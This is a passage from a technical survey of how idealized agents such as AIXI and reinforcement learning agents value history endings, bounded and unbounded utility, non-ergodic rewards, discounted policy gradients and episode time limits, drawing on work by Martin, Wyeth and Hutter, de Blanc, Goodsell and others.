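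The agent therefore treats ending as a reward of 0, although nobody wrote that number into its objective. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no future is worse than ending, but subtracting 1 from every reward puts them between −1 and 0, so that no future is better than ending. Suppose an agent can either end its history or receive 0.3 at every step. It prefers to continue, because 0.3 is more than 0. After the shift, it would receive −0.7 at every step by continuing, while ending is still worth 0, so it ends its history.

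Martin and colleagues prove that, when rewards are nonnegative, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to end the history, provided that some action has a value other than 0. They also prove that, when rewards are strictly negative, such an agent always takes an action that is certain to end the history if one is available.

The reversal can occur even when the history is not certain to end. Adding d to every reward raises a policy's recursive value by d times the expected total weight of the steps reached under that policy. In the perilous environment, this expected weight is 1 for the safe policy and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3 for the risky one.

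| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Safe policy | Risky policy | Better by recursive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | risky |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | risky |

The iterative value also reverses, but only once action 1's reward is below 0. The renormalized value always shifts by the same amount as the rewards, and so does the Choquet value if the list of possible rewards shifts too. The recursive and Choquet values therefore differ when rewards are negative. For example, after a reward range of 0 to 1 moves down by 1, a lost step still counts as 0 under the recursive definition but as −1 under the Choquet definition.

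A designer can avoid the dependence on the zero point by making the end an explicit state with its own reward. All the probabilities then add up to 1, so the four definitions agree, and a shift that includes the final state's reward doesn't change how the policies rank. The risky policy is worth 2/3 + 2w/3 on every definition, where w is the final state's reward. But the designer still has to choose w, and in this environment that choice determines which policy is best.

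The difference between an ending and receiving 0 forever also matters for an agent's starting beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", which makes AIXI nearly certain that it will receive 0 forever if it departs from some fixed policy. As long as AIXI expects more than 0 from that policy, it never departs from it and never learns that the belief is false. If the prior instead predicted that the history would end, the recursive value would be the same. But if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the predicted 0 forever becomes −1 forever, which still deters the agent. A predicted ending is still worth 0, which is now the highest value any future can have, so it no longer deters the agent.

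### Estimates that fade with survival

AIXI doesn't know how likely its history is to end, and it can't learn this in the usual way because it never observes an ending. Martin and colleagues compare its belief in a risky environment with its belief in a safe one that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each time the agent survives a risk, its belief shifts toward the safe environment, and nothing it can observe shifts its belief back toward the risky one.

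For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to the perilous environment and to an otherwise identical one in which action 2 yields a reward of 2 without risk. The recursive value of always taking action 2 is the average of 2/3 and 2, or 4/3, so the agent takes action 2.

| Times the agent has survived action 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the perilous environment | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/33 | 1/1025 |
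| Estimated chance that the next use ends the history | 25% | 17% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.05% |

If the environment is perilous, the true chance of ending is 50% at every step. An agent that has survived ten times has been extremely lucky, but it treats its survival as evidence that the environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of ending at the next step goes to zero along the actions it actually takes, whatever the true chance is.

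The four definitions also give closer values as the estimate shrinks. If the possible rewards are 1 and 2, the iterative, recursive, Choquet and renormalized values of always taking action 2 start at 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2. After five survivals they are 1.94, 1.96, 1.98 and 2, and the risky policy is clearly better under all four definitions.

This doesn't happen for actions the agent avoids. If the agent starts out 80% sure that the environment is perilous, the recursive value of always taking action 2 is only 0.93, so it avoids that action. Its percepts are then the same in both environments, and its belief stays at 80% forever. An agent with the same beliefs that uses the Choquet definition values the same policy at 1.47 and follows it. Experience may therefore not remove the disagreement, because the definition influences which experience the agent gets.

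### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability, or semimeasure loss, as the chance that no percept will come. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program can stop because it is a poor model of the world, without anything happening to the agent. A program can also describe the destruction of the agent's sensors without stopping, for example by printing blank observations forever and ignoring the agent's actions. No probability is missing in that case.

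Wyeth and Hutter propose that it is just as natural to regard the missing probability as ignorance. On this reading, the history continues, but some of the agent's models do not predict how. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, that contains every distribution giving each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the perilous environment, half of the probability after the first use of action 2 belongs to a reward of 2, and the other half could belong to any continuation.

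An agent with a set of distributions needs a further rule to get one number from it. For bounded totals, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value across the distributions in the set. An agent that maximizes the integral chooses the policy with the best worst case. Adding 0 to the list of rewards mattered because it made a worse distribution possible.

The two readings lead to the same choices under the conditions of Theorem 11, but not in general. Someone who thinks histories really end can assign any utility to an ending, including a high one. If rewards are between −1 and 0, for instance, a history that ends after one step has a higher total reward than almost any of its continuations. A Choquet integral over endless histories cannot reproduce that preference, because it gives a finite history the utility of its worst continuation.

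### Which values a computer can approximate

The definitions also differ in how far they are from being computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent should meet this standard, because an ordinary computer can't even approximate anything harder.

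Choosing the best action is especially hard because the agent may have to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. Leike and Hutter therefore also consider policies whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. With an infinite horizon, such a policy is limit computable under the recursive definition, but not under the iterative definition, at least for some choices of the universal computer that determines AIXI's starting weights. This difference disappears if the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime.

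If no reward is negative, the recursive value never falls as the calculation looks further ahead, because each later step adds either a positive amount or nothing. Under the iterative definition, the running value can fall as well as rise, because the calculation removes a reward it has already counted if the history turns out to end.

Wyeth and Hutter extend the favorable result to utilities that aren't sums of rewards. If the utility of each endless history is nonnegative and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the Choquet value of the best policy from below. This can fail if the designer chooses the utility of finite histories independently. The probability that a history ends at a given point is the probability of reaching that point minus the probability of continuing past it. A program can approximate both probabilities from below, but the estimated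 difference may rise or fall as the approximations improve.

A program can approximate the recursive value from below when rewards are 0 and 1, but if they are 0 and −1, it can approximate the value from above and typically not from below. Renormalizing also weakens computability. Leike and Hutter report that a program can approximate Solomonoff's original distribution from below, while the normalized version is only limit computable.

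These results favor the Choquet and recursive definitions if the goal is an ideal that programs can approximate. They are weak evidence about what an agent ought to want, since a value that is easy to approximate can still be the wrong one to maximize.

### Whether ignorance justifies pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the ignorance reading supports the Choquet value. Not knowing how a history continues is not by itself a reason to expect the worst. The cost of assuming the worst can be large, because it depends on the most extreme reward that the designer lists. Suppose a policy pays 1 at every step, but 0.1% of the probability is missing from the start, and the list of possible rewards goes down to −1,000. The Choquet value is

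0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = −0.001

The agent prefers a policy that is certain to yield nothing. The first policy has a recursive value of 0.999 and a renormalized value of 1.

A better argument supports a milder pessimism. An agent can't steer outcomes that none of its models predict, and outcomes that nobody steers are usually worse than those a capable agent brings about. This is a reason to treat lost steps as mediocre, with a reward between the worst on the list and what the agent could have achieved. In the perilous environment, w could then be above or below 1/2.

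Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking instead for a justified way to renormalize, following Solomonoff. His method in effect ignores the models that make no prediction at a given step and rescales the others' predictions. They add that there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and the alternatives can also reverse a choice. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the perilous environment and a barren one, in which action 2 always yields 0 and never ends the history. The agent can remove the missing probability in at least three ways.

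| Method | Chance that action 2 first pays 2 | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| renormalize each environment, then mix them | 1/2 | 1 |
| mix the environments, then renormalize at each step | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| keep only histories that never end | 0 | 0 |

Renormalizing each environment separately turns the perilous one into its safe twin, so the agent assigns probability 1/2 to a reward of 2 forever. Solomonoff's method renormalizes the mixture instead. Before the first reward, the mixture assigns probability 1/4 to a reward of 2 and 1/2 to a reward of 0, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The last method discards the perilous environment entirely, since the history there has no chance of lasting forever if the agent always takes action 2. This method uses a version of Solomonoff's distribution that Leike and Hutter show is not even limit computable.

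Suppose the agent has to pick one action and repeat it forever. If action 1 gives a guaranteed reward of 0.8 at every step in both environments, an agent that renormalizes before mixing picks action 2, while an agent that mixes first picks action 1. If the reward for action 1 is 0.5 instead, both of these agents pick action 2, and only the agent that discards finite histories picks action 1.

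## Bounding utility so that every expectation converges

If utility is unbounded, an agent with beliefs as broad as AIXI's has no finite expected value to maximize. The standard remedy is to bound the utility function, which makes every expectation converge to the same value however its terms are ordered or grouped. But someone has to choose the bound, and that choice can reverse how an agent ranks its options, even when a gamble has only two outcomes.

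### De Blanc's theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment and gets a number back. It has tried finitely many inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new one, k. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that agrees with its data.
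- There is a computable rule that takes any such function's program and returns a positive lower bound on its probability.
- The size of the utility is never below that of some unbounded computable function.

The sum defining the expected utility of k then fails to converge. Bounded utilities always give convergent sums, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

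Short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose a hypothesis computes a number by starting from 1 and repeatedly replacing x with 10^x, and each repetition makes the hypothesis a thousand times less likely.

| Repetitions | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-3 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10^-6 | 10^10 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10^-9 | 10^(10^10) | 10^9,999,999,991 |

A designer could penalize this particular trick more heavily, but de Blanc's proof shows that no computable penalty is enough:

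1. Number all programs, and let B(x) be the largest output that any of the programs up to number x gives for input k.
2. B exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. If it didn't, f plus some constant would always exceed B. But a program can make use of its own number p, so some program outputs f(p) plus that constant. B(p) must be at least as large as this output, which is a contradiction.
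3. For each program n, construct a hypothesis that matches the agent's data on the inputs it has tried. On any other input, the hypothesis runs program n on k, then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large as the result.
4. The lower bound on this hypothesis's probability is computable, so a computable function limits how fast the probability can shrink. B outgrows that function infinitely often, and each time the product of probability and utility has a size of at least 1.

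A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. Suppose that, for every number m, a program can verify from some finite beginning of a history that its utility is above m. Then every policy's expected utility is either +∞ or undefined. If, for every m, a program can also verify from some finite beginning that the utility is below m, then every policy's expected utility is undefined.

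De Blanc lists four ways to make expected utility converge. The simplest is to bound the utility function. The utility function could also depend on something other than perceptions, it could be uncomputable, or the agent could consider fewer environments. As an example of an uncomputable utility function, he sets the utility of a history equal to the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but its expected value is finite under a prior that gives the i-th program a weight of about 1/2^i, because any history the i-th program produces can be described using little more than log₂ i bits.

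### A failed counterexample

A supposed counterexample to the 2007 theorem, from an online forum, shows how much depends on the first assumption. Utility equals the environment's output, hypothesis i has probability 3/4^i, and its output is never more than 2^i. The expected utility is therefore at most

3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 3

although utility is unbounded. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent has too few hypotheses. De Blanc's agent must also consider, for example, a function that matches hypothesis 4 on every input tried so far and does something else on all the others. The counterexample gives this function a probability of zero. Its author accepted the objection.

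Another participant suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by its utility, so that the products shrink as 1/2^i. This conflicts with the second assumption, because calculating the penalty requires running the hypothesis's program, which may never halt. The rule for the lower bound must always return an answer. The theorem therefore applies to agents that penalize a hypothesis for the length of its description but not for the stakes it predicts, and doesn't show that unbounded utility is useless for every agent. The agents it applies to still include AIXI and others based on Solomonoff's theory, if their utility is unbounded.

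### Choosing a cap

The simplest bounded utility function counts every payoff above some cap as equal to the cap. Suppose an agent can choose between a 1% chance of 1,000,000 units and 2 units for certain.

| Cap | Value of the 1% chance | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | the sure 2 |
| 200 | 2 | tie |
| 1,000 | 10 | the 1% chance |
| none | 10,000 | the 1% chance |

A utility curve that levels off gradually gives much the same result. If a payoff of x has utility Cx/(x + C), an agent with C = 100 prefers the sure payoff, which has a utility of 1.96, to the 1% chance, which has an expected utility of 1.00. With C = 1,000, the agent prefers the 1% chance, by 9.99 to 2.00. Two agents with hard caps of 100 and 1,000 behave identically as long as no payoff exceeds 100, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

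If utility is capped at 2^m, the St Petersburg game is worth m + 1, because each of the first m prizes contributes 1 to the expected value and the remaining prizes together contribute 1 more. An agent with a cap of 1,024 values the game at 11, so it would rather have a sure 15. With a cap of 2^20, or about a million, the agent values the game at 21 and chooses to play instead of taking the 15.

For the Pasadena game, the agent needs a lower limit as well. If the designer caps both gains and losses at a million, the game is worth 0.693, and the agent plays it rather than take a sure 0.5. If the designer caps gains at a million and losses at a trillion, the game is worth 0.400, and the agent takes the sure 0.5. Both sums converge absolutely, so the order of addition no longer matters, but the designer now has to justify both limits.

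### Savage's seventh axiom

Some decision theorists regard bounded utility as a consequence of rational preference rather than an ad hoc fix. In their view, a utility function only summarizes preferences that obey certain axioms, so the axioms determine whether it can be unbounded. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which derives expected utility from such axioms, covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Savage's theory extends to gambles with infinitely many outcomes by adding an axiom called P7. Under one form of P7, if gamble B is at least as good as every outcome that gamble A might have, then B is at least as good as A.

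In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) explains how this conflicts with the St Petersburg game. Let B be the ordinary game and A a second game, played with a separate coin, in which every prize is 1 unit higher. B is worth more than any finite payoff, so it is better than every outcome of A, and P7 implies that B is at least as good as A. But A offers higher prizes with the same probabilities, so A is better than B. Bounding utility removes the conflict, because then no game is better than all of its own prizes.

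An agent could reject P7 and keep unbounded utility, but the remaining axioms don't guarantee that it ranks gambles with infinitely many outcomes by their expected utility. The conflict between P7 and unbounded utility doesn't by itself settle which one to give up.

### A game better than itself

Another proof assumes that outcomes can keep getting more than twice as good, and that a dominance principle holds for infinite mixtures, under which replacing every possible outcome of a gamble with something better improves the gamble. It doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, can compare every pair of options, or has transitive preferences.

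Take a game with prizes of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and replace each prize with a fair coin toss between nothing and the next prize up.

| Original prize | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Replacement | 0 or 1 | 0 or 3 | 0 or 9 | 0 or 27 |
| Average of the replacement | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Every replacement is an improvement, so the new game should be better than the old one. But the chance of winning 1 in the new game is half of 1/2, the chance of winning 3 is half of 1/4, and so on. These are the original probabilities, so the game would have to be better than itself.

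If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, even a weaker principle fails. It says only that a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing is itself no better than nothing, and likewise for gambles that are all better than nothing. Consider a game that pays +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The products of payoff and probability are

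1/2 − 3/4 + 9/8 − 27/16 + ...

If the agent groups the outcomes in pairs from the start, each pair has a negative total, so every part of the mixture is worse than nothing. If it sets the first outcome aside and pairs the rest, the first outcome and every pair are better than nothing. Strict versions of the principle therefore imply that the game is both worse and better than nothing.

Goodsell's symmetry argument for the alternating St Petersburg game gives this game a value of 0.2. Half the time the game pays 1, and otherwise it pays −3 times the payoff of another play of the same game, so its value v must satisfy v = 1/2 − (3/2)v. An agent that accepts this value must also accept that a mixture of gambles can be better than nothing even when every gamble in it is worse than nothing.

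### Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2024) describes a related conflict that doesn't require infinitely many outcomes. Suppose someone who is about to die has a ticket for one more year of happy life. They can repeatedly exchange it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work. Each trade seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is about 2 in 10^22.

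A theory of how to value such tickets has to take one of three positions:

- It can endorse the whole series of trades, which gives up an almost certain benefit for a minute chance of an enormous one. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories reckless.
- It can reject some trade, however many years the new ticket offers, because of the tiny increase in risk. They call these theories timid.
- It can approve of every trade but not of the whole series, which means giving up transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

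An agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless if its utility is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. For instance, if n more years have a utility of n/(n + 50), the agent accepts five trades and ends up with a ticket for 100,000 years. Those years have a utility of 0.9995, and no number of years can have a utility above 1. Another 0.1% cut in the chance of success would therefore lower expected utility by more than any extension could raise it, so the agent refuses the sixth trade even if the new ticket offers 10^50,000 years.

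*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) replies that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradoxes like this, as they have for most of history. A person can do so case by case, but an agent that follows a written rule would need another rule for when to set the first one aside.

### Sure things with infinitely many cases

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, trace the problem to what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose we divide all the possibilities into finitely or infinitely many cases, each with positive probability. If option A is at least as good as option B in every case, then A is at least as good overall, and if A is also strictly better in some case, it is strictly better overall. Savage's Sure-Thing Principle is the version with finitely many cases.

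Two St Petersburg games played with separate coins produce a contradiction. If the first game pays 16, the agent would prefer the second, which is still unresolved and worth more than any finite amount. The same is true for every other prize in the first game, so the principle implies that the second game is better. But the same reasoning applied to each prize in the second game implies that the first is better.

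Russell and Isaacs describe how this loses money for a character named Lin, who values money linearly. Lin owns a ticket for one game, and a stranger offers her a ticket for the other plus $100 in exchange. She spends $50 on a ride to make the trade, but on the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket pays only $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home with it, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket paid, so she was certain to be better off staying at home.

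Philosophers often defend the finite principle by pointing out that agents who violate it make such choices and sometimes pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that the defense works equally well for questions with infinitely many possible answers. They therefore keep the principle for infinitely many cases and give up unbounded real-valued utility.

They prove that a condition called Limitedness is necessary. It rules out any endless series of options in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. But it doesn't require value to be a single bounded number, and it leaves room for infinite value. In one of their examples, Maggie considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and the park better than staying home. She prefers the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the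 park only to break ties.

In general, preferences that satisfy their principle correspond to lists of numbers between −1 and 1. An agent compares two gambles by the expected value of the first number in each list, then the second if the first are equal, and so on. All these expectations converge. The list can have infinitely many levels of importance, but it must have a highest one. A designer who uses this scheme must still decide which outcomes belong to which level and how quickly each level approaches its bound.

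### Costs in finite cases

Ord objects that a bound forces us to change our values even in finite cases. For example, we can no longer give each additional happy life the same positive value regardless of how many other people there will be. An agent that caps the value of lives saved at 1,000 prefers saving 1,000 people for certain to a 99% chance of saving a million, because it values the first option at 1,000 and the second at 990.

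Goodsell illustrates the problem with a bar of chocolate. Suppose that n happy lives are already so close to the bound that more lives can add at most 0.01 units. An extra chocolate bar for someone living alone in the world adds 1 unit. The agent can improve one side of a fair coin toss:

- On heads, there will be one person, who could get the chocolate.
- On tails, 100n people will be born, and all but n will die painlessly as babies unless the agent saves them.

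The chocolate is worth half of 1, or 0.5 units, and saving 99n lives is worth at most half of 0.01, or 0.005, so the agent chooses the chocolate. Goodsell calls this judgment ridiculous. Raising the bound only increases the number of people needed to produce the same problem.

A bound can also make the agent's choice depend on people it can't affect. Suppose N happy lives have a utility of N/(N + 50), and the agent can save 10 people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 22. If nobody else exists, the sure option has an expected utility of 0.167 and the gamble 0.153. If 1,000 happy people live in a distant galaxy, the gamble is slightly better, at 0.95287 against 0.95283. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines an argument of this kind by Beckstead and Thomas, which appeals to "strange dependence on space and time". An exponential curve such as 1 − e^(−N/50) avoids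 this dependence, but it has no lower limit if total welfare can be negative.

Russell and Isaacs are themselves drawn to such objections. They discuss a Methuselah who would prefer any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed $1, provided the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function can represent them. Russell and Isaacs admit that they don't know what to think. They also warn against trusting intuitions about large numbers, citing an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. That warning weakens the complaint that unbounded utility leads to absurd gambles more than it weakens the chocolate example, which relies only on the judgment that a vast number of lives matters more than a snack.

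### Keeping unbounded utility

Goodsell keeps unbounded utility and gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle instead. He shows that an agent with unbounded utility can't keep the principle by declaring infinite gambles incomparable, or by denying that identically distributed infinite gambles are equally good. His proof uses three versions of the St Petersburg game. F counts from the first toss of a coin, S ignores that toss and counts from the second, and N uses a separate coin.

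1. Suppose the coin first lands the winning way n tosses after the first toss. S then pays 2^n. F pays 2 or 2^(n+1) with equal probability, an average of 2^n + 1. F is better by 1 unit for every n, so by the principle F is better than S.
2. Now divide the possibilities by the longer of the two waits in F and N. Each case has only finitely many outcomes and treats the two games alike, so F and N are equally good in every case, and therefore overall.
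3. The same argument shows that S and N are equally good. F and S must then be equally good too, which contradicts step 1.

Every comparison within a case involves finitely many outcomes, so the doubts about infinite gambles don't apply to it.

Goodsell then proves that the other principles are consistent with one another, so an agent can have unbounded utility, compare every pair of gambles, obey Savage's finite Sure-Thing Principle and respect stochastic dominance. Unbounded utility therefore doesn't make all sensible decision theory contradictory. But if payoffs are unbounded, these axioms don't require the agent to value a gamble at its expected value, even when that value is finite.

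Giving up the principle also weakens the case for unbounded utility. Some arguments for adding up welfare without limit assume that two gambles are equally good if they give each possible person the same chances of the same levels of welfare. Goodsell proves that this assumption conflicts with very modest principles of decision theory if there are infinitely many possible people. He therefore argues from examples like the chocolate bar, which don't depend on it.

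### Allowing only gambles whose expectations converge

An agent could keep both unbounded utility and ordinary expected value if, in every gamble it faced, the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrank quickly enough for the expectation to converge. A finite mixture of gambles with finite expectations also has a finite expectation, and a gamble's expectation stays finite when the agent learns something that had positive probability.

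Goodsell points out that the expectation of the St Petersburg game can diverge even if nobody guarantees the prizes and the chance of payment falls toward zero as they grow. Jeffrey's remark that anyone who offers the game is a liar therefore doesn't ensure that every expectation converges. If a prize of 2^n has a 1/n chance of being real, the game is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite. If the chance is 1/n², the game is worth only about 1.64. Whether the agent pays 2 units for a ticket then depends on how quickly its trust declines for prizes it will almost certainly never win.

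The philosophers Frank Hong and Martin Smith try to exclude divergent gambles by linking probability to knowledge. On their view, whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and the agent always knows some limits on the utility its options could produce. Someone might know, for instance, that a coin won't land heads 100 times in a row. Goodsell replies with the example of a dart that could land in any of infinitely many regions of a board, each with positive probability. A gamble that pays 1 divided by the probability of the region hit has an expected value of 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., and he sees no reason why knowledge about darts should rule out such a gamble.

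Penalizing the prior probability of high-stakes hypotheses would make the expectations converge by design, but it makes beliefs depend on values. If an agent divides the prior probability of every hypothesis by the utility at stake, a hypothesis with 10^100 units at stake starts with a probability of at most 10^-100. Raising that probability to 1% takes about as much evidence as correctly predicting 326 coin tosses in a row. A second agent that has the same evidence but doesn't value those units might already consider the hypothesis likely.

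The agent could instead consider only finitely many outcomes at a time, so that every expectation is a finite sum. But if the agent keeps thinking of more outcomes, its successive valuations form a running total. For the Pasadena game, the limit of that total depends on the order in which the agent thinks of the outcomes.

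## Averages and cut-offs in reinforcement learning practice

Engineers train reinforcement learning agents on finite batches of finite episodes, so every average they compute exists and doesn't depend on the order of addition. They still have to choose what to average over, how to weight the steps and where to cut an episode off. Some of these choices change the agent's goal, and others only affect how quickly or reliably it learns. A choice changes the goal if it would still lead to a different policy given unlimited data and a training method that always finds the best policy for its objective.

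### Average wealth and typical wealth

An agent starts with 100 units and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, use this game to compare two averages:

- Across many runs, average wealth grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per round.
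- Along one long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, so wealth changes by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) = 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are below the starting wealth of 100. After 1,000 rounds, the expected wealth is about 1.5 × 10^23 and the median is about 10^-21. Nearly all of the expected value comes from runs with around 714 heads, which are so unlikely that nobody will ever see one.

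In general, let X_j(t) be some quantity in run j at time t. The two averages are

average over runs = limit, as N grows, of (X_1(t) + ... + X_N(t))/N

average along run j = limit, as T grows, of (X_j(1) + ... + X_j(T))/T

Baumann and colleagues call a process ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value with probability 1. Suppose an agent repeatedly bets a fixed fraction F of its wealth on a fair coin, gaining 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Changes in its wealth are not ergodic, but changes in the logarithm of its wealth are. Each round multiplies the agent's expected wealth by 1 + 0.05F, while in a typical long run its wealth is multiplied by about √(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²) per round.

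| Fraction staked | Growth of expected wealth | Growth in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | −5.1% |

An agent that maximizes expected wealth should stake all its wealth, while one that maximizes long-run growth should stake a quarter of it. To see what learning agents do, Baumann and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, for 100,000 episodes, then ran each trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds.

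| Reward in each round | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| change in a function of wealth learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first agent was trained to maximize the mean, but it has both the lowest mean and the lowest median, because a hundred runs rarely include one with an extremely large gain. Over a million runs, its mean was about 48,010, compared with 15,883 for log wealth.

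The choice between wealth and log wealth changes the objective. The changes in log wealth add up to the final log wealth minus a constant, so the second agent has the utility function that Daniel Bernoulli proposed for money. Baumann and colleagues justify the logarithm by how wealth grows in this game, without appealing to psychology. But the growth process doesn't determine what a designer should want. Someone who runs a million copies of the agent and needs only their combined wealth has some reason to prefer the riskier policy. A third utility function, an exponential that engineers often use to make agents cautious, led the agents to stake nothing.

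Agents that maximize the long-run average reward have the same problem. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that this average is still computed over runs before taking the limit as time grows, so staking everything still maximizes it.

Their other example is less of a challenge to expected value. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route earns 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. Because a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, the expected total also favors the safe route if the robot makes at least 23 trips. The mistake is to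 average over a single trip, whereas in the coin game the expected total favors the full stake over any number of rounds.

*Beyond expected value* (2025) combines the two averages by maximizing (1 − λ) times the expected discounted return plus λ times the growth rate along a run. The designer still has to choose the weight λ. The 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues describes this method, the learned transformation and a third approach that trains on longer sequences of bets. Researchers have applied all three only to fairly simple tasks, and they still lack a good measure of how far typical benchmarks are from being ergodic.

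### An update that drops part of the discount

Policy gradient methods train an agent in small steps. Each step changes the policy's parameters in the direction in which the objective rises fastest, called the gradient. Let ψ_t be the direction that makes the action at step t more likely, and let Q_t be the expected discounted reward from step t onward. Counting steps from 0, the two updates are the expected values of

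with the full discount: ∑ γ^t × ψ_t × Q_t

as usually implemented: ∑ ψ_t × Q_t

The true gradient of the expected discounted return discounts the rewards inside Q_t and also weights the decision at step t by γ^t, so later decisions count for less. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 has a weight of only 0.0066, and the agent learns little from it. According to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023), practitioners drop the γ^t weight to make training more stable and less noisy. Their version still discounts the rewards inside Q_t.

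*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the second update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. The paper's example has two steps. At the first, the agent continues with probability p and otherwise stops. At the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability q. Separate parameters control p and q.

If the update were a gradient, we could find the objective's value at any policy by adding up the changes along a path to it, and every path would give the same answer. For small changes in p and q, the usual update implies that the objective changes by

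γ × q × (change in p) + p × (change in q)

There are two ways to move from a policy with p and q near 0 to one with both near 1. Raising p first adds nothing, and then raising q adds 1. Raising q first adds nothing, and then raising p adds γ. With γ = 0.9, the same final policy would have to be worth both 1 and 0.9. The true discounted gradient has a factor of γ in both terms, so both paths give 0.9.

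In a second example, the agent must choose action A with the same probability at every step, and the update leads to the worst possible policy.

| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | +1 | −2 | +100 | 99 |
| always B | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

Suppose γ = 0, so only immediate rewards count. The true gradient depends only on the first step and points toward choosing A. The usual update also includes the second step, where B's immediate advantage is twice as large, so it pushes the agent toward always choosing B. That policy has the lowest discounted total, −1, and the lowest undiscounted total. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for values of γ such as 0.99 if episodes are long enough.

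They also reviewed eight algorithms in a popular software library. All eight left out the explicit weight on later decisions, and only one of the eight papers drew attention to this. In an October 2026 revision of their paper, they add that the proof doesn't automatically cover the complete algorithms, several of which change the update in other ways. An update can also improve an objective without being its gradient. Methods that drop the weight work well in practice, and nobody has fully explained why. Still, an engineer can't assume that such an agent is maximizing the discounted return in its specification, or any other single function.

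### When a time limit counts as an ending

Engineers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps so that the agent experiences more varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways to value an episode that stops after T steps:

real ending: r_1 + γr_2 + ... + γ^(T−1) r_T

interruption: r_1 + γr_2 + ... + γ^(T−1) r_T + γ^T v

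Here v is the agent's estimate of the value of continuing from the state it has reached. Using this estimate in place of rewards the agent hasn't seen is called bootstrapping. At a real ending, v is 0, much as the recursive value is 0 once a universal agent's history ends.

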